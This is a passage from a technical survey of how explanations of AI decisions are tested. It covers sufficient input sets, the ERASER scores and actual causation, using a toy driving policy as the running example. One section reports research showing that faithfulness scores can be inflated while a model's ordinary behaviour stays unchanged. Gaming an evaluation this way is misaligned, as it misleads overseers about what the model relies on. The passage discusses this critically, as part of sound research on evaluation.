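The neural additive model outputs yes if $F(x) \ge 0$ and no otherwise. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the smallest sufficient set for such a model.

Suppose the answer is yes. Let $\Delta_i$ be the most that $f_i$ can fall when input $i$ moves anywhere in its range. Since the inputs don't interact, their worst cases simply add up, so a set $U$ of inputs can safely vary as long as

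$$\sum_{i \in U} \Delta_i \le F(x).$$

Freeing the inputs with the smallest possible falls first therefore gives the smallest explanation. If $F(x) = 5$ and the four possible falls are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the first two inputs can vary, because together they lower $F$ by at most 3. Freeing a third would raise the possible fall to at least 6, so the explanation keeps the other two.

The exact falls are slow to compute, so the verifier narrows down each one only until their order is clear. A binary search along that order then finds the cut-off, which for 1,000 inputs takes about ten questions about the full model. On a credit dataset, this method took 133 seconds to find the smallest sets, which averaged 3.8 inputs. Removing inputs one at a time in the dataset's own order took 474 seconds and left 12.4. Starting with the inputs to which the model was least sensitive also left 3.8, but took 408 seconds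 and could not guarantee that the set was the smallest. On a home-loan dataset, the new method was slower than using the dataset's own order, taking 318 seconds rather than 146, but its sets were about a third of the size.

The best evidence for insisting on proof comes from a comparison with sampling. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each question to the verifier with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took only five to seven seconds, but when they tested the resulting sets with the verifier, just 31% on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data were sufficient. The samples missed dips that changed the answer, even though each $f_i$ is a curve in a single variable and so among the easiest functions to sample.

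An additive model can't represent the driving policy, though, because it leaves out the interactions that a switch input depends on. The policy turns left at $(S, A, B) = (1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, but not at $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. In each pair, every input is 0 once and 1 once, so an additive model's two scores add up to the same total for both pairs. But that total would have to be at least zero for the first pair and below zero for the second.

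In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) restored interactions by letting each component depend on a group of inputs. They proved that finding the smallest set is then $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even when group size has a fixed limit, but they found two ways to make the problem manageable.

One method applies when the interactions are sparse enough that overlapping groups merge into small blocks that share no inputs. The blocks then behave like the separate inputs of an additive model, and the method finds the smallest set exactly. On all nine datasets tested, its sets were smaller on average than those found by removing inputs one at a time. For German credit records, it kept 31% of the inputs and took 216 seconds, while the better of the two removal orders kept 55% and took 1,620 seconds.

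The other way is to use a stricter test of sufficiency. When two components share an input that is free to vary, the test uses the worst value for each component separately, even if the two values differ. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the test can reject some sets that are sufficient in that sense.

For example, the driving policy's score can be written as $SA + (1-S)B - \tfrac{1}{2}$, with one component for each line. For the set $\{A, B\}$, the proof may treat the sign as down in the first component and up in the second, so both give 0 and the proof fails. The set $\{S, A\}$ passes. The stricter test picks out exactly the inputs the policy read, but only because of how the formula is divided into components. If the whole policy is a single component, $\{A, B\}$ passes too.

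### Training a network to output its own sufficient set

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid searching altogether. In their method, sufficient subset training, a network learns to give both an answer and a score between 0 and 1 for each input, and the inputs that score at least 0.5 form its explanation. During training, the network runs a second time with the remaining inputs replaced, and the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \alpha L_{\text{match}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

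The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards giving the same answer on the masked input. The third is the usual penalty on the size of the mask, where $m_i$ is the score of input $i$. The objective resembles a selector's, but it also trains the network being explained. This training can make small sets of inputs sufficient for the network, but the method can't explain a policy that is already trained.

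The researchers tried three removal rules: a fixed value, random draws, and an adversarial attack that searches a small range for replacements that change the answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used the attack to compare their networks with three search methods applied to ordinarily trained networks.

| Method | Pixels kept | Sets still sufficient | Time per image |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|
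| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |

The gain in speed is very large. The other differences are harder to interpret, because they may come from the networks as well as from the explanations. Training for explanations also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it did not lower accuracy, and 99.3% of the pixel sets were sufficient with 1.4% of the pixels.

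The researchers call the share of sets that pass the test "faithfulness", but it measures sufficiency under a chosen removal rule, not how the network reached its answer. It also does not prove sufficiency, because an attack can miss a replacement that would have changed the answer, as sampling did for the additive models.

The removal rule made a large difference. On MNIST, the networks kept 24% of the pixels when zeros replaced the rest, but only 0.65% when random values did. The researchers suspect that a fixed replacement pushes the network towards out-of-distribution inputs. With film reviews the order reversed: the networks kept 29% of the text when a standard mask symbol replaced the rest and 50% when random words did, perhaps because random words can change a review's meaning. (On MNIST, 0.65% is about five pixels. That is very little to recognise a digit by, so the choice of pixels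 may itself be carrying the answer.)

The same explanation can also pass under one replacement rule and fail under another. The sets that Anchors found for MNIST remained sufficient 97.5% of the time under the attack but only 16% of the time when zeros replaced the other inputs. A claim that some inputs are "enough" therefore means little unless it specifies which replacements it covers. The formal definition at least requires researchers to state them.

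### A guarantee about behaviour, not a record of use

The two proofs about the driving policy give an overseer useful guarantees. The proof for $\{S, A\}$ guarantees that the car turns left whenever the sign is up and the yellow line bends left, whatever the white line does. The proof for $\{A, B\}$ guarantees that it turns left whenever both lines bend left, with or without the sign. The proofs rule out exceptions, which test driving cannot do when a policy has too many possible inputs to try them all.

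But the set $\{A, B\}$ leaves out the sign, which the policy read, and includes the white line, which it never read. Both proofs follow from the table of inputs and actions without using the column that lists what the policy reads.

The same thing happens in decision trees, where anyone can see which inputs the model tested. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) describes a tree with four inputs, all equal to 1. The tree tests $x_1$, then $x_3$, and gives its answer. One minimal sufficient set is $\{x_1, x_3\}$, the inputs it tested. The other is $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, which omits $x_1$, although its value determined the branch, and includes $x_2$ and $x_4$, which the tree never tested.

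Preferring the smaller set would give the right answer here, but it doesn't help choose between $\{S, A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, which are the same size. It can also leave out inputs that the model did use. Izza and colleagues give another tree that answers yes if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. When only $x_2$ is 0, the tree tests all four inputs, but $\{x_3, x_4\}$ is sufficient. Across their datasets, 32% to 47% of paths tested more inputs than a proof needed, depending on the program that built the trees. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such paths even in trees built to be as small as possible. They call the extra tests redundant, which is reasonable if the goal is a short guarantee, but an account of what the tree did has to include them.

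A more promising reply is to list every minimal sufficient set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows how to represent all of these sets compactly in one logical circuit, called the complete reason. For the left turn, the sets are $\{S, A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. This list shows that $A$ was necessary, but it treats $S$ and $B$ alike, even though the policy read only one of them.

Izza and colleagues also consider allowing only sets made up of inputs on the tree's path, which would rule out $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$. This works because a tree's path records which inputs it tested. An ordinary neural network feeds every input into its first layer, so it has no such record. Proving that a set is sufficient also doesn't establish whether it identifies a cause of the action.

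The proof rules out an effect of road-works signs on the car's steering only when both lines bend left. When the lines differ, the sign determines whether the car turns. An overseer given only $\{A, B\}$ might wrongly conclude that the signs play no part in the steering.

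## The view that removing the highlighted inputs must change the action

Sufficiency alone can't show which inputs influenced an action, because the whole observation, including the scenery, is always sufficient. Even a minimal sufficient set can include an input that the policy never read, as $\{A, B\}$ does. Many researchers therefore add another test. If the policy relied on the highlighted inputs, removing them should change the action, as erasing the piranha plant changed Mario's direction in Zuo and colleagues' experiment.

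In easy cases the two tests agree. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, examined a network that misclassified the four-word film review "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough to produce that classification, and replacing any one of them reversed it, while replacing "book" did not.

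### The two ERASER scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set out the standard form of the test in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its original answer when it sees $x$. For a highlighted set $E$, write $x_E$ for the input with only $E$ kept, and $x_{\setminus E}$ for the input with $E$ removed. Then

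$$\text{sufficiency}(E) = p(x) - p(x_E), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(E) = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus E}).$$

Both scores measure how much the model's confidence drops. A good explanation should have a low sufficiency score, because confidence drops little when the model is given only the highlighted words, and a high comprehensiveness score, because confidence drops a lot when those words are removed. The name "sufficiency score" is confusing because a lower score means a more sufficient set, and several later papers reverse the sign. Some explanation methods rank words instead of selecting them, so DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

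One test used LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input, to explain a film-review classifier. Removing the words LIME picked lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average (the comprehensiveness score), compared with 0.058 for words picked at random. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.093 (the sufficiency score), compared with 0.330 for random words. So LIME had found words that mattered, but removing them left most of the classifier's confidence intact on average.

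DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these scores to models that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. They regarded such models as faithful by construction, provided the selecting and predicting parts are independent, because the predicting part receives only the selected words. A selector paired with a stand-in predictor has the same structure, but the guarantee covers only the stand-in.

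The raw scores also depend on what a model does with no input at all. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It answers "no attack" even for an empty text, so an explanation that highlighted nothing scored 0.971 out of 1 on their version of sufficiency, where higher is better. To correct for this, they compare each score with the confidence that the model loses when everything goes:

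$$D_0 = \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(\varnothing)\big),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the input with everything removed. In terms of the two ERASER scores, their normalised versions are

$$\text{NormSuff}(E) = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, \text{sufficiency}(E))}{D_0}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(E) = \frac{\max(0,\, \text{comprehensiveness}(E))}{D_0}.$$

Carton and colleagues clip both scores to between 0 and 1, where higher is better. If the model is just as confident in its answer with no input as with the full input, $D_0$ is zero and neither score is defined. For a car that drives straight on by default, both scores could be undefined for most of its actions.

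Comprehensiveness detects explanations that leave something out but not those that include too much, so it doesn't quite serve the purpose that the argument for a necessity test gave it. If an explanation highlights the whole observation, removing it leaves nothing, and the explanation gets a perfect 1 on both normalised scores whenever $D_0$ is above zero. To find a highlighted input that has no effect, a researcher has to limit the size of the highlighted set or test inputs one at a time.

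### Changing one input at a time

An input passes the test of counterfactual necessity if changing it changes the action. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) call such an input a but-for cause in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. In the row to explain, the yellow line is the only but-for cause. Straightening it stops the left turn, but taking down the sign or straightening the white line doesn't.

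They also give graded versions, which are probabilities over a chosen range of situations, or contexts. If $a$ is the input's actual value and $y$ the actual action, then

$$\alpha_i = \Pr\big(\text{changing } x_i \text{ alone changes the action} \,\big|\, x_i = a,\ \pi(x) = y\big),$$

$$\beta_i = \Pr\big(\pi(x) = y \,\big|\, x_i \text{ set to } a\big).$$

The necessity score $\alpha$ is the share of contexts in which the input was a but-for cause of the action, among those where the input has the value $a$ and the action occurs. The sufficiency score $\beta$ is how often the action occurs when the input is fixed at $a$ and the other inputs vary.

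Computing $\alpha$ exactly takes too long for most models, so Mothilal and colleagues estimate it by generating counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that get a different answer. They used these to check the features that LIME and SHAP, another popular ranking method, ranked highest. On an income dataset and a credit dataset, altering features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than altering any of the top three. On hospital data with more than 200 features, altering LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than altering its first. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

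Watson and colleagues use "necessity" for something else. For a condition $c$, such as "the sign is up and the yellow line bends left", they define

$$PS(c) = \Pr(\pi(x) = y \mid c \text{ holds}), \qquad PN(c) = \Pr(c \text{ holds} \mid \pi(x) = y).$$

$PS$ is the probability of sufficiency, and $PN$ the probability of necessity. They have been compared to precision, the share of a search's results that are right, and recall, the share of all the right results that it finds. $PN$ is high when the condition covers most of the situations in which the model gives a particular answer, and it involves no imagined change to the input. For the driving policy, "sign up and yellow line left" has a $PS$ of 1 and a $PN$ of 1/2, because it holds in two of the four situations that lead to a left turn. "Both lines left" has the same scores.

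### When either of two inputs would do

Redundancy is the main difficulty for all tests based on removing or changing inputs. If two smoke detectors have tripped and either can start the sprinkler, disconnecting one leaves the sprinkler running, even if the controller acted on that one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most causal research on neural networks has this problem, because researchers alter part of an input or a network and watch the output, and so systematically miss causes that were each enough alone. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory these methods follow, had already accepted that an event can cause an effect that would have happened without it. An overseer using such a test could wrongly conclude that a policy ignored a forbidden input, because deleting the input may not change the action even when the policy used it.

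Text is often redundant. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, of which human annotators had marked only one. The marked words alone fully preserved the model's verdict (a sufficiency of 1.0 on their scale), but removing them lowered its confidence by only 0.001. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found much the same in film reviews, using explanations that highlighted a tenth of the words. The model's confidence averaged 85.8% when given only the highlighted words and 77.7% when given only the others.

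A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the input contains the same evidence twice. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how far redundancy alone can lower the score. They take two models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4).$$

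Both models output 1. Suppose an explanation ranks the inputs, and a researcher removes them in that order and scores the explanation by the average loss over the four steps. The best order for $f_{\text{or}}$ removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, with losses of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1. These average 0.6, so no explanation of $f_{\text{or}}$, however accurate, can score higher. For $f_{\text{and}}$, removing $x_1$ and then $x_3$ gives losses of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.925.

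These limits also vary between real language models. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest that any order of removal could achieve. For a text of only 12 words, this requires checking about 479 million orders, so they use an approximate search for longer texts.

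Removing inputs in groups can deal with redundancy. If someone cuts off both detectors, the valve stays shut. But a 120-by-160-pixel camera image, like those in Duckietown, has about 184 million pairs of pixels, and the redundant clue may be much larger than one pixel. Watson and colleagues check every subset of inputs, but they consider this feasible only after merging the raw inputs into a few meaningful parts. They reduced emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

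Testing highlighted inputs as a group also reveals little about each one. Changing the sign and the white line together can stop the left turn without showing which of the two the policy used.

The graded scores are another way to address this problem, because an input that is redundant in one context may be decisive in another. Four of the eight situations lead to a left turn. The sign is up in two of them, and taking it down stops the turn in one, so the sign's $\alpha$ is 1/2. The white line bends left in three of them, and straightening it stops the turn in the two without a sign, so the line's $\alpha$ is 2/3.

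| Input | Read on this occasion | Changing it alone stops this turn | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| $S$ (sign up) | yes | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $A$ (yellow line left) | yes | yes | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| $B$ (white line left) | no | no | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Averaging raises the sign's score above zero, but it raises the white line's score even more, so the white line now ties with the yellow one. The averages accurately describe the policy's behavior across all eight situations, but they don't help someone who wants to know about this turn. They also count every situation equally, including some that may rarely occur, such as a temporary yellow line with no road-works sign.

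It takes less work to look for a similar situation without the redundancy. If the white line were straight, the car would still turn left, but removing the sign would then prevent the turn. Halpern and Pearl build a similar check into their definition of an actual cause. The tester must know, or search for, the input acting as a backup.

### Scoring the left turn

The driving policy is small enough that its ERASER scores can be worked out by hand. It outputs definite actions rather than probabilities, so $p$ here is the proportion of left turns when the removed inputs take random values. On the full observation, $p(x) = 1$.

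Both $\{S, A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ guarantee the left turn, so each has a sufficiency score of $1 - 1 = 0$. They differ on comprehensiveness. Removing $\{S, A\}$, the two inputs that the policy read, leaves only the white line, which bends left. Half the time there is no sign, and the policy follows the white line to the left. The other half of the time the sign is up, and the policy follows the yellow line, which bends left in half of those cases. The comprehensiveness score is therefore

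$$1 - \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\right) = 1 - \tfrac34 = 0.25.$$

For $\{A, B\}$, removing both lines leaves the sign up, so the policy follows the yellow line, which bends left half the time. The comprehensiveness score is $1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5$.

| Highlighted set | $p$ when kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | $p$ when removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
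| $\{S, A\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\{S, B\}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\{S, A, B\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

$\{A, B\}$ does better on the two scores together than $\{S, A\}$, the pair that the policy actually read. Normalising increases this advantage. With everything removed, the car turns left half the time, so $D_0 = 0.5$, and $\{A, B\}$ gets a perfect 1 on both normalised scores while $\{S, A\}$ gets 1 and 0.5.

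In the table, removing the yellow line alone lowers $p$ to 0.5, but removing the sign as well raises it back to 0.75, because without a sign in its input, the policy follows the white line, which also bends left. An explanation that correctly includes the sign therefore scores lower for including it. Replacing removed inputs with zeros instead of random values makes the problem worse, giving $\{S, A\}$ a comprehensiveness of 0 and $\{A, B\}$ a score of 1.

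*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two criteria with an adjustable balance between them, which can identify important inputs that either criterion alone would miss. But no weighting of the two ERASER scores can rank $\{S, A\}$ above $\{A, B\}$, because the two sets tie on sufficiency and any positive weight on comprehensiveness puts $\{A, B\}$ ahead.

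$\{A, B\}$ is useful for knowing what the policy would do if its inputs changed. The white line is a backup, so someone who wanted to prevent the left turn would have to account for it. But that doesn't make $\{A, B\}$ an account of what the policy did.

### High scores without better explanations

Another weakness of the scores doesn't depend on redundancy. Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's scores can rise sharply while its predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs stay the same. This can happen because masked text looks different from ordinary text, so a model can respond to it differently. Both scores depend on the model's responses to masked text, which users never see.

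For explanations of film reviews based on attention weights (a measure of how much a network draws on each word), comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Averaged over four explanation methods, it rose by 0.59 on the film reviews and by 0.63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Sufficiency, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, rose by only 0.05 on the film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had less room to improve because the models were already confident when they saw only the highlighted words.

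There is a ceiling on how far the two can rise together. With the sign of sufficiency reversed, the sum is

$$\big[p(x_E) - p(x)\big] + \big[p(x) - p(x_{\setminus E})\big] = p(x_E) - p(x_{\setminus E}) \le 1,$$

because $p(x)$ cancels and what remains is a difference between two probabilities. The average sum went from 0.14 to 0.78 on the film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. Even words highlighted at random reached 0.77 on the film reviews, about twice the 0.37 that LIME scored, which was the best result for an unaltered model.

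These manipulations show that a high score is weak evidence when a policy's developer knows about the test and wants to pass it. Because they were deliberate, they don't show that ordinary models have inflated scores. A policy that hasn't been manipulated may also respond oddly to masked inputs because it has never seen any, which is one reason for tests such as ROAR that retrain the model on masked inputs.

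### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both ERASER scores widely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists them among the established tests of faithfulness but notes that the tests in use are not equivalent. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the scores to measure how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations. Edin and colleagues' warning is relevant here because removing a layer produces a different model, which may have a different best possible score.

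Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, also applied the graded scores to explanations of models that predict whether a drilling site will contain oil or gas. LIME or SHAP sometimes ranked one feature above another that scored higher on necessity or sufficiency. The calculation changes one feature at a time and holds the others fixed, which may be unrealistic for measurements of the same rock.

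Some of the criticism concerns how the scores remove words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether the normalised scores rate a real explanation above a random one. Comprehensiveness did so in 39% of comparisons and sufficiency in 35%. When they blanked out part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to its importance, instead of deleting whole words, the figures rose to 53% and 46%. Ties count against a score in this test, and some of the real explanations may have been no better than random, so flaws in the scores don't fully explain the low figures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) criticises these softer versions because they can penalise an explanation method merely for how much information its importance values remove,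 and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that better measurement won't settle the matter. They construct a model with four inputs in which sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Scaled to probabilities, the model's confidence on the full input is 1. Keeping only inputs 2 and 3 gives 0.35, and keeping only 3 and 4 gives 0.30, so 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency. Removing 2 and 3 leaves 0.25, but removing 3 and 4 leaves only 0.05, so 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness. The rankings conflict even though the model is well behaved, in that adding an input never lowers its confidence.

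They conclude that a highlighted set can mean either that these inputs were enough for the answer or that the answer depended on them, and that people have to choose between the two meanings based on what the explanation is for. This seems right but incomplete. An overseer usually wants to know which inputs the policy used, and the left-turn example shows that both claims can be true of a set that misidentifies those inputs.

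Their main case study raises the same problem. American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, and official guidance requires the reasons to describe "the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by baseline Shapley values. This method switches the factors one by one from a reference applicant's values to the real applicant's, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

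The method gives the sign no credit for the left turn when the reference sets all three inputs to 0. Of the six orders, the sign starts the left turn in one, stops it in another and makes no difference in the other four. The two lines get 1/2 each. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list both lines, although the policy used only one, and would omit the sign that determined which line it followed.

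## The view that an explanation must name an actual cause

An applicant who asks a bank why it refused them credit wants to know what caused that one refusal. Philosophers call this actual causation, to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". For the left turn, scores based on removing or changing inputs wrongly rated the white line, an unread backup, above the sign. On the causal view, an explanation has to name an actual cause of the action, so the definition of that term has to separate causes from backups.

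The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern replaced the definition's most complicated condition with a simpler one.

### The definition, condition by condition

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. The calculation starts from a context, which is a set of values from outside the model. In the driving example, the context is the state of the road, which fixes $S$, $A$ and $B$, and an equation then gives $Y$. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, a researcher replaces its equation with a constant and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

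Let $X$ be one or more variables, $x$ their actual values and $Y = y$ the outcome. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $Y = y$ if three conditions hold:

1. AC1: $X = x$ and $Y = y$ both happened.
2. AC2: there are other values $x'$, and a set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w^*$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w^*$ changes the outcome. In symbols, $Y_{X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w^*} \neq y$.
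3. AC3: no smaller part of $X$ meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition, and it is the ordinary but-for test when $W$ is empty and $X$ is a single variable.

Halpern's standard case is a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Preventing only one of them would not have stopped the fire, so neither is a cause by itself. Preventing both would have stopped it, so the pair is a cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of that cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under his definition.

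The set $W$ matters when one possible cause preempts another. In the sprinkler example, the controller checks the left smoke detector first and stops at the first alarm. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the left and right detectors and $V$ the valve. Let $C = \lnot D_1 \land D_2$ mean "the controller went on to the right detector and found an alarm", so that $V = D_1 \lor C$. Both detectors tripped, so $C$ was 0. The but-for test counts neither alarm as a cause. But with the left detector silent and $C$ held at 0, the valve stays shut, so the left alarm was a cause. Silencing the right detector changes nothing, whatever else is held fixed, so the right alarm wasn't a cause or part of one.

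Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, a researcher could also set $W$ to values it never had, which made some odd things count as causes. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires it, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the prisoner's death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2015 version avoids this by allowing only values that occurred.

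### What caused the left turn

In a model that contains only the three inputs and the output, the yellow line is the only but-for cause of the left turn at $S = A = B = 1$, so $\{A\}$ is a cause. Changing the sign and the white line together also stops the turn, while changing either alone doesn't, so $\{S, B\}$ is a cause too. There are no others, since any other set that stops the turn contains $A$ and so fails AC3. The sign and the white line have the same status, as they did in the list of minimal sufficient sets.

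Suppose the policy computes $Y = P \lor Q$ from two internal steps, $P = S \land A$ ("the sign is up and the yellow line bends left") and $Q = \lnot S \land B$ ("there is no sign and the white line bends left"). We call this the sign-first program. When the sign is up, $Q$ is 0 whatever the white line does, so the program doesn't need to read $B$.

The both-lines program adds a third step, $R = A \land B$ ("both lines bend left"), and turns left if any of the three steps gives 1, so $Y = P \lor Q \lor R$. Its eight-row table is the same as the sign-first program's, because the sign-first program already turns left whenever both lines bend left. The following table shows the changes for both programs.

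| Change | Held fixed | $P$ | $Q$ | $Y$, sign-first | $R$ | $Y$, both-lines |
|:--|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| none | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $S = 0$ | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $S = 0$ | $Q = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A = 0$ | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B = 0$ | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $S = 0$, $B = 0$ | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the sign-first program, the sign is now a cause by itself, because taking it down while holding $Q$ at its actual value of 0 stops the turn. The yellow line is still a cause. The pair $\{S, B\}$ no longer qualifies, because $S$ is enough without $B$. The white line isn't part of any cause, since changing it leaves $P$ and $Q$ unchanged. So the inputs that count as causes are exactly the two the policy read. Neither proofs of sufficiency nor the ERASER scores could establish this.

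In the both-lines program, the car still turns with the sign down and $Q$ held at 0, because $R$ is still 1. Changing $B$ alone doesn't stop the turn either, because $P$ is still 1. Only changing both $S$ and $B$ stops it, so $\{S, B\}$ is again a cause. This result is fair, because the program did use the white line when it calculated $R$.

The two programs steer identically in every situation, but the white line helped cause the turn in only one of them. An overseer therefore could not determine from test drives which program was in the car.

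### Causes and sufficient sets are two sides of one table

The definition of an actual cause becomes much simpler when the model contains only inputs and an output. The inputs don't affect one another, so any input that a researcher doesn't change keeps its actual value, and holding it fixed makes no difference. The causes are then the smallest sets of inputs that can be changed to produce a different action.

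Bassan, Amir and colleagues used such groups of inputs to find their smallest explanations, because a sufficient set must contain at least one member of each. Conversely, any set with a member in every cause is sufficient, because a change that flips the action alters every member of some cause and so alters at least one input in the set. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that contain a member of every cause. For $\{A\}$ and $\{S, B\}$, these are $\{S, A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, the same two sets that the proofs gave.

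A theory from engineering leads to the same result. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects actual causes with a standard method for finding faulty parts. Suppose an OR gate outputs 0 although one of its inputs is 1. This output contradicts the assumption that every gate works. A diagnosis is a set of parts that removes the contradiction when the engineer assumes they are faulty. Here the OR gate alone is a minimal diagnosis. Bertossi shows that a part is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the other members of that diagnosis are the further changes the part needs to make a difference.

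To explain a classifier this way, Bertossi treats its actual output as the fault and its inputs as the suspects. For the left turn, suppose that the car should not have turned. That contradicts the assumption that the readings of $S$ and $A$ are both right, and also the assumption that the readings of $A$ and $B$ are both right. The smallest ways to remove both contradictions are to doubt $A$, or to doubt both $S$ and $B$. So the contradictory assumptions correspond to the sufficient sets, and the diagnoses to the causes. (Bertossi calls each member of such a pair an actual cause, where Halpern calls it part of one.)

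Bertossi points out that the method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it is easy to apply to a system whose internals nobody can inspect. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the sign-first program from the both-lines program. Switching to causes doesn't help an auditor who distrusts proofs of sufficiency because one of them names the white line, unless the model also contains internal steps.

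### From causes to explanations

A cause isn't always a good explanation. "The yellow line bent left" is a cause of the car's turn, but it doesn't explain why the car was following the yellow line. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) therefore uses a definition with both a causal part and a sufficiency part.

It starts from the idea of a sufficient cause. $X = x$ is a sufficient cause of an outcome if both occurred, at least one member of $X$ is part of an actual cause, setting $X$ to $x$ produces the outcome in every context, and no smaller part of $X$ will do. An explanation is relative to a set of contexts $\mathcal{K}$, which can be the situations that the person asking considers possible. It has to meet three conditions:

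1. EX1: in every context in $\mathcal{K}$ where $X = x$ and the outcome both occur, some member of $X$ is part of an actual cause. Setting $X$ to $x$ also produces the outcome in every context in $\mathcal{K}$.
2. EX2: no smaller part of $X$ meets EX1.
3. EX3: $X = x$ and the outcome occur together in at least one context in $\mathcal{K}$.

If $\mathcal{K}$ contains all eight situations, $\{S, A\}$ explains the left turn. If the person asking already knows that the sign was up, $\mathcal{K}$ shrinks to four situations and $\{A\}$ is the only explanation. This matches how people talk, since a driver explaining the turn usually wouldn't mention a sign that the passenger had also just seen.

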